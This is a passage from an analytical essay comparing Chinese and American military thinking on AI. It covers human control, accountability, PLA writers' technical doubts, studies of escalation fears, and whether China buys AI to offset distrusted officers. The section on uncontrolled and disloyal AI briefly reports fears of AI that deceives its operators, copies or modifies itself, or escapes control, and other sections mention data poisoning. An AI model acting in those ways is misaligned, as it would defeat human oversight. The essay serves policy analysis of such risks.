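The weak point is the move from 4 to 5. Commanders delegate decisions to subordinates all the time and remain responsible for the results. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) opens by quoting Admiral Hyman Rickover, who told Congress in 1961 that someone who delegates responsibility still has it. By the same logic, a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon could be held responsible for whatever it does.

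A defender of the argument could reply that delegating to a captain is different, because a court can try the captain as well as the colonel. With a machine, all the blame falls on the colonel, which is unfair if nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the colonel must be able to foresee roughly what the machine will do and to stop it, not that he must make every decision himself.

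The responsibility argument is about who ought to decide, and it could hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than a person. A machine is no less reliable because it cannot bear blame. A thermometer, for example, cannot be held responsible for a wrong reading, but it measures a fever better than a hand on the forehead does.

The earlier comparison between an officer and a machine can include this. Let *R* be the value a leader places on having a person answer for the decision. Leaving disloyalty aside, the leader should keep the officer when

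*h* × *L* < *m* × *L* + *R*

If an error does 100 units of harm, and the officer errs 5 percent of the time and the machine 3 percent, the expected harm is 5 units with the officer and 3 with the machine. The leader should then keep the officer only if he values accountability at more than 2 units. In the American account, a distrustful ruler accepts a worse machine to avoid a disloyal officer, whereas the leader here accepts a less accurate officer to have someone who can answer for what happens. The leader's choice may be reasonable, but in war the officer's additional errors would kill people.

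Blame could still affect reliability indirectly. An officer who fears a court-martial may check a target twice. He may also hide his mistakes, or approve whatever the machine recommends because he can point to the recommendation later. In 2003, a Patriot operator approved fire on a misidentified aircraft despite being answerable for the decision. It would take experiments, rather than the responsibility argument, to show which of these effects is larger.

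### How Tsinghua scholars define the human role

Speeches and newspaper articles rarely specify what "human control" requires. A group at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing has tried to be more exact. Since 2019, CISS has held 14 dialogues on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and each side has published three glossaries, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) came from a group that included two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

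| Term | Meaning in the glossary | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent weapon | A weapon with some ability to make decisions and to recognize, track and attack targets by itself | Keep the ability to intervene when the weapon is highly autonomous |
| Meaningful human control | Human confirmation at critical points, instead of relying only on a machine's judgment | Confirm when verifying the target, when aiming and before the strike |
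| Operation authorization | Authority for an AI system to act within a defined scope | Set the limits and supervise |
| Controllability | Human judgment throughout development and use | Be able to direct, suspend or stop the system, and bear final responsibility |

Of the first two entries, one requires a person to confirm each strike, which puts that person in the loop, while the other only requires that a person be able to intervene, which may mean being on the loop. The authors note that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term in China and that the definition is their own understanding of it. They compiled the looser definition, that of intelligent weapons, from two decades of Chinese scholarship. A Chinese promise of human control could therefore mean either standard, and a supervised autonomous weapon would meet the looser one.

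CISS also defines reliability separately from responsibility. A reliable system consistently does what its users intend under various conditions, has some resistance to attack and has a fallback if it fails badly. Responsibility appears in the entry on controllability, so the glossary, unlike much of the *PLA Daily* writing, doesn't treat a machine's lack of accountability as a defect in its performance.

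### The charge against the United States

On March 11, 2026, a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defense ministry, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded that American companies let the military use their AI without restrictions, and that American forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry published his answer in Chinese and English under the title *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*.

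Jiang condemned using AI militarily without restriction, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, letting it "excessively affect war decisions" and "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". He said these choices erode ethical restraint and accountability and could lead to a loss of control like the one in *The Terminator*. The question left little doubt that he meant the United States, though he did not name it.

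In the English version of his answer, China believes that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese version has only the more general principle that people should take the lead in military uses of AI. Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026), an English report by the state news agency, put the clause about weapons in its first sentence. Foreign readers therefore got a firmer commitment than readers of the ministry's Chinese version.

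Eight days earlier, the foreign ministry had made a related complaint when a television reporter asked about American plans to use AI to look for weaknesses in China's power grids and other networks. Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). The reporter had also quoted someone familiar with the Pentagon's position, who justified the plans by pointing to China's "lack of guardrails".

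*美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (Liu and Li, 2024), a Chinese study of AI in American military strategy, describes the American turn to AI as an attempt to continue a tradition of winning through technology. Liu and Li expect the United States to favor machines because of how it has fought before, whereas Robert Work expected authoritarian governments to favor them because of how those governments see people. Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, relies less on national character. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) describes a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Xiao adds that the two countries need to build trust in the technology itself as well as in each other.

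There is some evidence for Jiang's charge. Fudan University's *Anthropic and the Risks of AI Military Applications and Their Governance* (2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to let the government use its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or large-scale surveillance, and that the government then told agencies to phase out the company's products. The Pentagon clearly didn't want a supplier to limit how it used AI, but that doesn't mean it wanted AI to make its decisions. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) quotes one of the Pentagon's stated aims, which was to "augment warfighter decision-making".

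American officers also make arguments that could appear in *PLA Daily*. *The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data* (Shackelford and Lilly, 2026), an article on the U.S. Army's website, argues that the Army's advantage will come from commanders who understand and question their tools, not from algorithms that generate optimal solutions. Jiang's wording is also less absolute than it first appears. He said that AI must not affect decisions "excessively", which implies that some influence is acceptable, but he did not explain how much.

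### Whom the texts are for

The main objection to the Chinese account is that it may be diplomacy or propaganda. Promising human control is easy, suits China's position at the United Nations and makes the United States look irresponsible. The extra clause in Jiang's English text fits this suspicion, as does a commentary published the next month in a Chinese military outlet. According to a South China Morning Post summary reposted by Loosley (2026), in *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"*, the commentary called it "inevitable" that the PLA would embrace AI, and the headline cited the "strategic value" that AI had shown in the Iran war, even though Jiang had just condemned the American use of AI in that war.

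Defenders of the texts can reply that most are not addressed to foreigners. *PLA Daily* is in Chinese, and its readers are mainly serving soldiers and armed police. Its warnings also began well before the 2026 dispute. A contributor to *PLA Daily* (2020) described a prisoner's dilemma in which great powers adopt AI they know to be unsafe because none dares to fall behind. The contributor warned that enemies could poison a system's data, that several AI systems on one battlefield could interact badly, that human supervision might weaken or disappear, and that faster decisions would tempt countries to strike first. These dangers apply to the PLA as much as to anyone else, so the article was probably not written as anti-American propaganda.

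This reply counters the idea that the doctrine is only a show for foreigners, but governments also direct propaganda at their own soldiers. Officers who fear that software will replace them might welcome being told that they are indispensable. Lim points out that nothing appears in *PLA Daily* without institutional authorization, so the articles can't show what individual officers believe. He treats them as evidence of "institutional commitment", meaning a position the PLA has repeatedly endorsed in public and would find awkward to abandon.

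*PLA Daily* has also published writers who are more impatient with human limits. One (*PLA Daily*, 2020) wrote that earlier wars had a "human in the loop" but future wars would have "data in the loop", with people playing only a supporting role in processing reconnaissance. Another (*PLA Daily*, 2021) called decisions based only on a commander's experience dull and slow. This writer put the cycle of observing, deciding and acting at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003 and almost no time in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, when drones found and struck targets. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study for Japan's defense ministry, Iida (2022) finds that the PLA's debate about future war assumes AI and officers will share command decisions, each making up for the other's weaknesses.

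None of this strictly contradicts the official account. Sorting satellite images is not the same as ordering an attack, and a commander who gets help from AI can still have the last word. But while a commander with ten minutes can question a recommendation and ask for another source, one with ten seconds can do little more than accept or refuse it, even if doctrine requires that people decide.

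## The third account: both militaries doubt AI for the same reasons

In both the American account and the Chinese official account, it is the other country that trusts machines too much. According to a third account, specialists in both countries distrust today's military AI, mostly for the same technical reasons: it is hard to explain, easy to fool and unreliable in conditions its developers didn't foresee.

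People who attend meetings between the two sides sometimes come away thinking that both militaries doubt AI for the same reasons. A contributor to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* writes that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about the future of AI, whatever their political differences. But people who join these meetings are probably more worried about AI than most of their colleagues. What Chinese specialists write for one another is better evidence, and it may also reveal more than official plans, which CSET calls poor indicators of how AI development goes in practice.

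### What Chinese defense experts distrust

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) searched for such writing in CNKI, China's largest academic database. He read 130 articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or using it. Of those 59, 20 were by people at the PLA or its academies, 16 by people in the defense industry and 12 by academics at civilian universities. Most of the other 11 had no listed affiliation.

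Openly criticizing the PLA can harm a career in China, so Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA lacks it. This is a reasonable way to read cautious authors, although some of them may have been promoting their own research.

He found little trust in AI as it then existed. The doubts concerned six properties:

- **Explainability**, or whether people can see why a system gave its answer. Some authors called this one of the main bottlenecks in AI's development and thought unexplained answers would be risky in nuclear command or early warning.
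- **Controllability**. Authors feared that losing control could escalate a conflict.
- **Reliability**. One fear was that unreliable AI weapons would make war between great powers more likely.
- **Robustness**, or whether a system keeps working when conditions change or an enemy interferes. A neural network may fail on adversarial samples, which are inputs that someone has designed to make it err.
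- **Predictability**. Authors expected more accidents from systems whose behavior nobody can foresee.
- **Bias**, especially in image recognition. Authors worried that biased systems would misjudge situations and raise false alarms.

Bresnick's authors worried about both overtrust and distrust. They mentioned automation bias, and they expected that soldiers who didn't trust a system would use it poorly or not at all.

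Some of the doubts are out of date. Authors wrote that AI struggled to understand abstract concepts and could not reason beyond mathematical calculation. Current models can clearly do both, but almost all of these articles predate ChatGPT, which came out a month before the end of the period Bresnick covered. The complaint about explainability is less dated. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) still argues that soldiers may have little reason to trust an opaque system, because they don't understand how it works and so can never fully predict what it will do.

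Other problems were more specific to China. Authors at a naval academy complained that the military still kept some data on paper. The PLA has no recent combat data, and its exercises are less intense than real war, so an AI trained on them may behave differently in battle. Authors also criticized the quality of Chinese sensors and the lack of common technical standards. The American military has problems with data and networks too, but it has much more recent combat experience, so the two militaries' reasons for doubting AI are only partly the same.

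Bresnick notes that many of the authors in his sample had no access to secret programs, and he does not claim that any of them influence the PLA. Censorship may also have removed some articles and softened others.

### Matching American statements

Bresnick says these doubts largely match the Pentagon's own, but he did not compare the two countries systematically. Several of them have an official American counterpart. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also ran a program on explainable AI. Its aim, as quoted in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, was to help people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners.

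| Concern | Chinese authors | American official position |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | People may not trust recommendations that nobody can explain | Staff should understand the AI they use and trust it "appropriately" |
| Controllability | People may be unable to control AI completely | Operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways |
| Reliability | AI's limits make it hard to use in war | Each system should have well-defined uses, and developers should test it for those uses throughout its life |
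| Bias | Biased systems may misjudge a situation | Developers should take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
| Data | The PLA lacks combat data and shares its data badly | The Pentagon has difficulty exploiting its data for war |

The match is close, but these are different kinds of text. The Pentagon's principles set goals for its staff but don't describe how far existing systems fall short. The Chinese authors describe shortcomings they have no power to fix. The table therefore shows that the two sides recognize the same problems, but not that they consider them equally serious.

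Civilian documents overlap in a similar way. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) rates the overlap between American and Chinese documents as strong on poor reliability and limited transparency to users, and as moderate on robustness, bias and explainability. The Chinese documents tended to describe a lack of explainability as inherent in AI, while the American ones expressed more optimism about governing it.

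Some overlap is inevitable because engineers in both countries build similar neural networks and run into the same faults. Chinese authors also read a great deal about the American military. In a sample of 140 Chinese articles, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* found that 90 mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other foreign countries combined. A Chinese officer who warns about black boxes may have seen the problem in his own unit or read about it in an American report. If many of the warnings are borrowed, the agreement between the two countries is weaker evidence of what the PLA has learned from its own systems.

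### Doubts in *PLA Daily* and the engineering journals

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, used a source closer to the PLA's leadership. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he examined every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of about 370 articles, 132 referred to the military use of AI. Decision-making was the most common application, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons with 27.

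The articles described many of the dangers that Bresnick found:

- Unmanned weapons might escape human control, or strike first when nobody intended it.
- Biased training data could cause malfunctions.
- Military operations could move faster than political leaders can decide, so that a crisis escalates by accident.
- An enemy could use camouflage to mix false data with true, or contaminate the data that a system learns from.

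Some authors pointed out that ChatGPT predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, and concluded that its answers on military subjects missing from that data would be random.

Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and that its concerns resemble those in American articles. The articles behind this conclusion are good evidence that the party lets its officers read about these dangers, since *PLA Daily* prints nothing without authorization. They are weaker evidence of how much anyone worries about them, because Takagi counts the articles that recommend each main use of AI but not those that describe each danger.

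The most recent of the three studies is RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). It reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025, drawing the articles from 16 journals in which PLA-linked researchers often publish. Most of the research was about improving the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The news coverage also gave a lot of space to logistics.

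The doubts here are more practical. Researchers lack training data from real air combat and have little from underwater sensors. They worry about hallucinations, in which a model invents information, and about errors so unlike human ones that users won't think to look for them. An enemy might also feed a system fake signals, maps and videos. One *PLA Daily* article warned that AI might change the nature of the fog of war instead of removing it.

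Another warned of "information cocoons", in which an algorithm keeps a commander from seeing evidence or options that don't fit the patterns it has found. Liu reports that *PLA Daily* used the same term in its June 2026 warning about AI sycophancy, so the concern continued after the period Wang and colleagues studied.

PLA writers also doubt the people who will use the machines. One compared AI to a violin, arguing that the player's skill matters more than the instrument. A writer at the Nanjing Army Command College argued that officers must learn to ask suitable questions and understand a model's limits. Others proposed standard training courses, a library of example cases, and software that adapts its recommendations to the user. Both official accounts tend to focus on whether the soldier or the algorithm is the weaker link. These writers worry more that an officer who doesn't understand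 a program will use it badly, even if the officer is competent and the program works well.

The RAND sample may make Chinese engineers look more confident than they are. Many of the journals don't put full articles online, so the researchers often had to rely on abstracts or summaries. Authors usually use the abstract to promote what a new method can do and tend to leave its limitations for later in the article.

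### Why the studies disagree about escalation

All three studies found that Chinese authors had technical doubts about AI, but the studies differ on whether those authors fear that AI will escalate conflicts.

| Study | Material | Period | Fear of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 59 of 130 academic articles | 2020–2022 | Widespread |
| Takagi | 132 of about 370 theory articles in *PLA Daily* | 2023 | Present, but not counted |
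| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 journal articles and news pieces | January 2024–July 2025 | Little |

In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick (2024) found that authors feared AI would speed up operations until people lost control of them, opaque systems would misjudge a crisis, and governments racing each other would deploy weapons before testing them properly. Almost every paper he read on escalation said AI would make it harder to control. This view contradicts much of the PLA's theory of crises, which holds that China can control escalation and even benefit from it.

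Wang and colleagues found relatively little discussion of escalation and list this among the PLA's possible blind spots. They suggest that PLA researchers may not appreciate the danger, may discuss it only in secret journals, or may leave it to civilians, though there are several other possible explanations.

Plenty of evidence shows that Chinese authors remained interested in escalation after 2022. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reports that Chinese analysts' trust in AI remains relatively low, and that they want humans to stay central to nuclear command. Their reasons include unexplainable errors, rushed decisions and unintended escalation. Yuan cites articles from December 2024 and February 2025. Jamestown, an American research organization, describes an April 2025 article in which Zhang Gaosheng, of the China Institute of International Studies, explained how AI in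 nuclear command could raise the risk of escalation.

*PLA Daily*, a newspaper that the RAND researchers searched, printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, with its warning about first strikes, in January 2025. One essay is consistent with "relatively little" discussion, but it shows that the subject had not disappeared from military writing.

**Choice of journals.** The 16 journals in the RAND sample include *Control Theory and Applications*, *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*. An engineer writing there about radar jamming has no particular reason to discuss nuclear war. Bresnick's articles most often came from *National Defense Technology* and *Military Digest*, which publish broader essays, and none of the seven most common journals in his sample is among RAND's 16. Chinese authors also write about nuclear matters in a separate literature,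 which was already growing when European Leadership Network's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) compiled an annotated bibliography of it.

Wang and colleagues found little about AI in military medicine and search and rescue, but they caution that articles on these topics might appear in journals they didn't survey. The same may be true of articles on escalation.

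Bresnick's search terms biased his sample in the opposite direction, toward authors who worry about strategic stability. He searched titles and abstracts for seven pairs of terms, six of which combined AI or machine learning with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability". The seventh, "weapon" with "artificial intelligence", was broader and may have found many of the articles.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* shows how much the choice of articles matters. It used the same database as Bresnick and covered all of his years, plus earlier ones, but selected articles with "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Caution was rare in that sample, and the great majority of authors wanted China to adopt AI urgently.

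Two researchers can honestly report figures this far apart if they sample different kinds of articles. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Chinese authors write 1,000 articles on military AI, 100 about strategy and 900 about engineering. Escalation comes up in 80 of the strategy articles and 9 of the engineering ones. A researcher who finds only the strategy articles will report that 80 percent discuss escalation, and one who reads only the engineering articles will report 1 percent. The true figure across all 1,000 articles is about 9 percent.

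The party is unlikely to have banned all discussion of AI's risks. *PLA Daily* ought to have been among the first publications to follow such a ban, but Takagi found warnings about escalation there in 2023, and the essay on AGI appeared in 2025. China's Ministry of National Defense also warned in March 2026 that AI could run out of control.

Censorship might still affect whose AI an author may criticize. Wang and colleagues quote researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology who thought autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action. Their example was "an individual hegemonic country", which presumably means the United States. An author may find it safer to write that American AI could start a war than to write the same about Chinese AI.

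The best explanation for the disagreement is that the studies searched different journals for different terms. Their findings are compatible if strategists worry about escalation while engineers rarely write about it. Bresnick shows what Chinese authors think when they address the subject, but neither he nor the RAND researchers can say how common the worry is in the PLA as a whole. A better test would be to run the same search in the same journals for every year.

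### Uncontrolled and disloyal AI

Wang and colleagues also found little about uncontrolled AI, whereas Bresnick and Takagi both found authors who feared losing control of it. These authors may not all mean the same thing by losing control. Some may mean that a fault could make a drone attack the wrong target, and others that an AI could deceive its operators to pursue its own goal. Better target recognition would not fix the second problem.

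Chinese civilians do discuss deceptive AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes computer scientists at Peking University who expected that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, would end in catastrophe by default. It also quotes a Chinese standards body that told companies to be cautious with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. According to Tsinghua CISS, China's second AI Safety Governance Framework calls for better emergency responses when AI escapes control. This fits RAND's suggestion that the PLA leaves such subjects to civilians, although the AGI essay in *PLA Daily* also raised the problem of control.

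The RAND researchers found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", though other Chinese government bodies regulate AI output and even penalize content that defames the PLA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may assume any AI it uses will be politically acceptable. If so, it has paid little attention to one of the main objections to the American account, that machines might be no more loyal than officers. But engineering journals are an unlikely place to discuss political loyalty, so the lack of such articles there is weak evidence of what the PLA assumes.

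### Do shared doubts lead to shared behavior?

Two militaries with the same doubts about AI can still treat it differently, because their decisions also depend on what each expects to lose by waiting.

Suppose a new system works with probability *p*. If it works, the military gains *G*. If it fails, the military loses *L*. Doing without it costs *F*, because a rival pulls ahead. The military should field the system when

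*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > −*F*

Suppose two governments both think the system has a 70 percent chance of working, with a gain of 30 if it does and a loss of 100 if it doesn't. The expected result of fielding it is 21 − 30, a loss of 9. A government that expects to lose 5 by waiting should wait, while one that expects to lose 15 should field it. They trust the machine equally, but an outsider who saw only their decisions might wrongly conclude that one of them trusted it more.

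Both countries seem to think that waiting is risky. Most of Bresnick's authors believed the United States was ahead in military AI, while American officials feared that China would overtake them. Hu Xiaofeng, who co-wrote the AGI essay, had argued in 2016 that China could make up for late mechanization by buying equipment, but that AI was different. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote, because a war might not leave China enough time. Both militaries doubt AI, but the fear of falling behind could lead them to field systems they don't trust.

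Takagi found another reason for the PLA to go ahead: its writers expect AI to change war itself. Some pointed to ChatGPT as evidence that a large enough model can develop abilities its predecessors lacked, so today's faults may not last. Others hoped a new kind of war would make the old problems irrelevant. One compared them to horse manure in London, which was a serious problem until cars replaced horses. The PLA's ambition, in a phrase Takagi quotes, is to be a first-class army that designs wars while second-class armies respond to them.

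The horse analogy is not very reassuring. Cars solved the manure problem by replacing the horses, but a war between machines would still have an enemy, who would have even more reason to jam sensors and fake data. Takagi is undecided. He notes that the airpower theorists of the 1920s were wrong to think bombing alone could win wars, but also that Germany beat France in 1940 with fewer and worse tanks because it had a better idea of how to use them.

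Doubts about technology can even lead a military to delegate more to machines. The authors Bresnick studied worried that an enemy would jam the links between drones and their operators. Some wanted better networks. Others wanted more autonomous drones that would depend less on those links, which an author might prefer even while doubting that the drones are reliable.

There is little sign that these doubts have stopped the PLA from building AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes the PLA's interest in systems that process huge amounts of public data to support strategic decisions. Yuan finds that Chinese experts recognize the nuclear risks but are generally confident that deterrence will remain stable, partly because nuclear powers hide and harden the forces they would use to retaliate.

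Most authors who describe AI's faults want to fix them with more research. Those Bresnick studied suggest methods that learn from small amounts of data, more realistic simulations and better testing. Bresnick found at least one who explicitly urged caution in applying military AI. In the sample of 140 articles, Li Hao and Du Yanbo were among the few to warn the PLA against adopting AI hastily. They thought reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

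## Whether China is using AI to make up for officers it does not trust

According to the substitution thesis, China's military may rely on AI despite doubting it, because it doubts its officers more. For this to be true, China's leaders must distrust their officers and be buying AI partly for that reason. There is good evidence of the distrust, but much less that it is one reason they are buying AI.

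### What the PLA thinks is wrong with its commanders

In 2015 a slogan called the "five incapables" began to appear in *PLA Daily*. According to the slogan, some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors want, make a decision, deploy their troops or cope with the unexpected.

Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, explained this slogan and four others to a commission that advises Congress. His testimony, *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* (2019), includes Harvard professor Alastair Iain Johnston's count of the *PLA Daily* articles that used each slogan through 2018.

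| Slogan | In use since | The doubt it expresses | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two incompatibles | 2006 | The PLA isn't modern or capable enough for its missions | 120 |
| Two inabilities | 2013 (revived) | The PLA can't fight a modern war well enough, and its officers can't command one well enough | 169 |
| Two big gaps | 2013 | The PLA lags behind the country's needs and behind the most advanced militaries | 78 |
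| Three whethers | 2014 | Will the PLA always obey the party? Can it win? Can its commanders lead? | 27 |
| Five incapables | 2015 | Some commanders lack the basic skills of command | 163 |

The total of 557 counts some articles more than once because they use several slogans, but the proportions are still useful. The three slogans that criticize commanders make up almost two-thirds of the total, while the only one that questions loyalty, the "three whethers", makes up about 5 percent. The PLA's public complaints about its officers are therefore mostly about competence. These figures may understate the party's worries about loyalty, which are more embarrassing to print. Blasko also noted that the "three whethers" had been appearing more often each year.

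Blasko doesn't think these articles are a trick to make foreigners underestimate China, because the PLA rarely translates them into English and leaves the slogans out of the defense white papers it writes for foreigners. He concludes that China's leaders aren't confident the PLA can beat a modern enemy, and so prefer deterrence and pressure short of war.

But self-criticism can also be for show. By early 2015 the Chinese military press was complaining about "problem shows", in which units tried to impress their superiors by reporting faults, often the same ones as in earlier training. How often a slogan appears is therefore a poor measure of how bad the officers are.

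The Chinese sentence behind the "five incapables", which Blasko quotes in a footnote, is narrower than the usual English version. It describes some commanders as unable to do these things *once they are away from their staff*. Decision support software could give such a commander something like a staff wherever he goes. That would help him in battle, but it would not make him less dependent on support.

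The PLA's main remedy, at least until 2019, was training. In 2016 the army said it was holding 17 large exercises to deal with the "five incapables". In the summer of 2018 all four services held courses on the problem for senior officers. The Central Military Commission issued guidance in January 2019 suggesting that officers who made honest mistakes while trying to solve problems should not lose promotions over them. These efforts make it unlikely that China's leaders had given up on their officers.

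Blasko's examples also suggest that new technology doesn't easily make up for weak officers. A battalion with China's newest tank lost an exercise in 2018, and its commander said his men had studied only what older tanks could do. Other commanders reportedly "do not dare" to use their new kinds of forces. Officers like these might ignore a decision aid, or follow it without understanding it.

### The purges and doubts about loyalty

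Most of the evidence that China doubts its officers' loyalty comes from the purges. On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. The party expelled both on September 21. Xinhua's brief English notice, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), mentions only serious violations of discipline and law. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) reports that the leadership's charges included disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty.

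These charges don't prove that either man was disloyal. Jaehwan Lim writes that the reasons for their removal remain uncertain, and that some analysts think they clashed with Xi over how fast the PLA could learn to fight jointly. Xi has also purged many civilians. *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* (2026) reports that the party meeting in October 2026 confirmed 33 expulsions, including those of a former industry minister and a former senior diplomat. So Xi's distrust isn't limited to soldiers, and nobody attributes the purge of diplomats to a wish to replace them with AI.

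Whatever the motive, the purges have worsened the PLA's shortage of competent commanders. Lim describes Zhang and Liu as the last two men at the top of the military with substantial operational experience. In 2009, as a regional commander, Zhang warned that the PLA was falling further behind foreign militaries because it had not fought for so long. Lim cites an estimate that permanent appointees hold barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts and acting ones nearly half. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that new full generals had taken over some key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to fill many other senior posts.

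The commission still had only two members in early December 2026, according to *共軍反腐持續…軍委5人落馬剩習近平、張升民*, a report from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Lim sees two possible reasons why Xi has left the other seats empty. Xi may accept lower readiness in exchange for political control, or he may regard the commission as a formality because he and his personal staff now make the important decisions. Either explanation could be true even if Xi does not think software can do a general's job.

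The party's latest response to disloyalty is to choose officers more carefully. That December the commission issued new rules on evaluating, promoting and rotating them. A *PLA Daily* commentary, summarized in RTP's *China revê critérios de promoção militar para reforçar lealdade política*, admitted that political loyalty is "difficult" to assess, especially in "two-faced" officers who hide their motives. It blamed vague criteria, infrequent checks and limited tools. It called for observing officers on and off duty, along with inspections and audits, to ensure that command and weapons stay with people the party trusts.

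The full rules, which Xinhua did not publish, might include some use of AI to monitor officers. But the commentary treats disloyalty as a problem of finding out who is loyal. At least as RTP summarizes it, the commentary doesn't suggest solving that problem with software that advises commanders or takes over their work.

### What the PLA asked companies to build

The best evidence about Chinese purchases comes from Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul of CSET. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In a request for proposals, a military describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The total is weaker evidence about command than it sounds, because it includes requests for robots, virtual reality, smart manufacturing and data collection. The researchers chose not to count how many requests were for decision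 support, since many were too vague to classify or covered several tasks.

The decision support requests themselves varied a great deal:

- Some were for systems to predict unrest, political tension and natural disasters from news, social media and business data.
- At least one was for software to help commanders at the operational level, who run campaigns, plan responses to major events.
- Others were for tools to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, or to recognize targets in satellite images, sonar and video.
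- One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The CSET researchers take this as a sign of experiments and prototypes, and found no requests for major weapons systems. A government planning to depend on software instead of its generals would eventually need a larger and better-tested system. China might be developing one in secret, which the dataset would not show because it contains only public requests.

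The CSET report is slightly inconsistent about whether the PLA wants AI to make up for officers it doesn't trust. In its summary, the report states as fact that the PLA sees decision support as a way of "compensating for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps". In its findings section, it says only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in such systems because it doesn't trust its officers' decision-making skills. The footnote there cites an earlier article by Bresnick, not any of the 9,000 requests. The researchers therefore brought the claim about motive to the documents rather than finding it in them.

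The same pattern appears in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article the three published in *Foreign Affairs* a month later. They write flatly that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command", but they say only that the PLA "may be tempted" to use AI as an alternative to its weak and inexperienced officers.

Compensating for officers is different from replacing them. A program that reminds a colonel to guard his supply route compensates for his inexperience but leaves him in charge. If the program sent the order itself, it would replace him. Almost all the decision support requests are for programs that leave the officer in charge, though a system that controls 80 aircraft would let one headquarters do the work of many pilots and mission commanders.

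### Why purchases do not reveal a motive

The United States buys many of the same things. Probasco and her colleagues found Chinese requests that looked "strikingly similar" to the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors, troops and weapons of all its services. The Pentagon also has AI projects for operational planning and targeting, including Maven. Buying such software therefore doesn't by itself show that a military distrusts its officers.

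They describe one difference, which is that the PLA also wants AI to follow foreign news, identify populations' political views and manipulate what its adversaries believe. But this has little to do with trust in officers, because no officer, however loyal and capable, could read millions of social media posts.

Probability shows how little such purchases can reveal. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance that distrust is China's main reason for buying decision support. If it is, there might be a 95 percent chance of seeing requests like these. If China is just modernizing like everyone else, the chance might be 90 percent. After seeing the requests, the person should raise the 40 percent to

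0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 41 percent

These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both explanations make the purchases very likely. Thousands more requests of the same kind would not help much either.

A few of the PLA's requests are closer to what a leader worried about loyalty would buy, since they are for software that watches people instead of advising them. One program would monitor mobile phones and give "scoring of and early warning about personnel" based on how many dangerous websites they had registered on. These included gambling, loan and pornography sites, which can leave a person open to blackmail. Other projects would monitor attempts to reach foreign websites.

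The CSET researchers could not tell whether the people to be monitored were PLA personnel or others, and they describe many of the network surveillance requests as routine cybersecurity. Any military has to worry about spies blackmailing soldiers who have gambling debts. Software that detects disloyal staff also does not take over any of a general's decisions.

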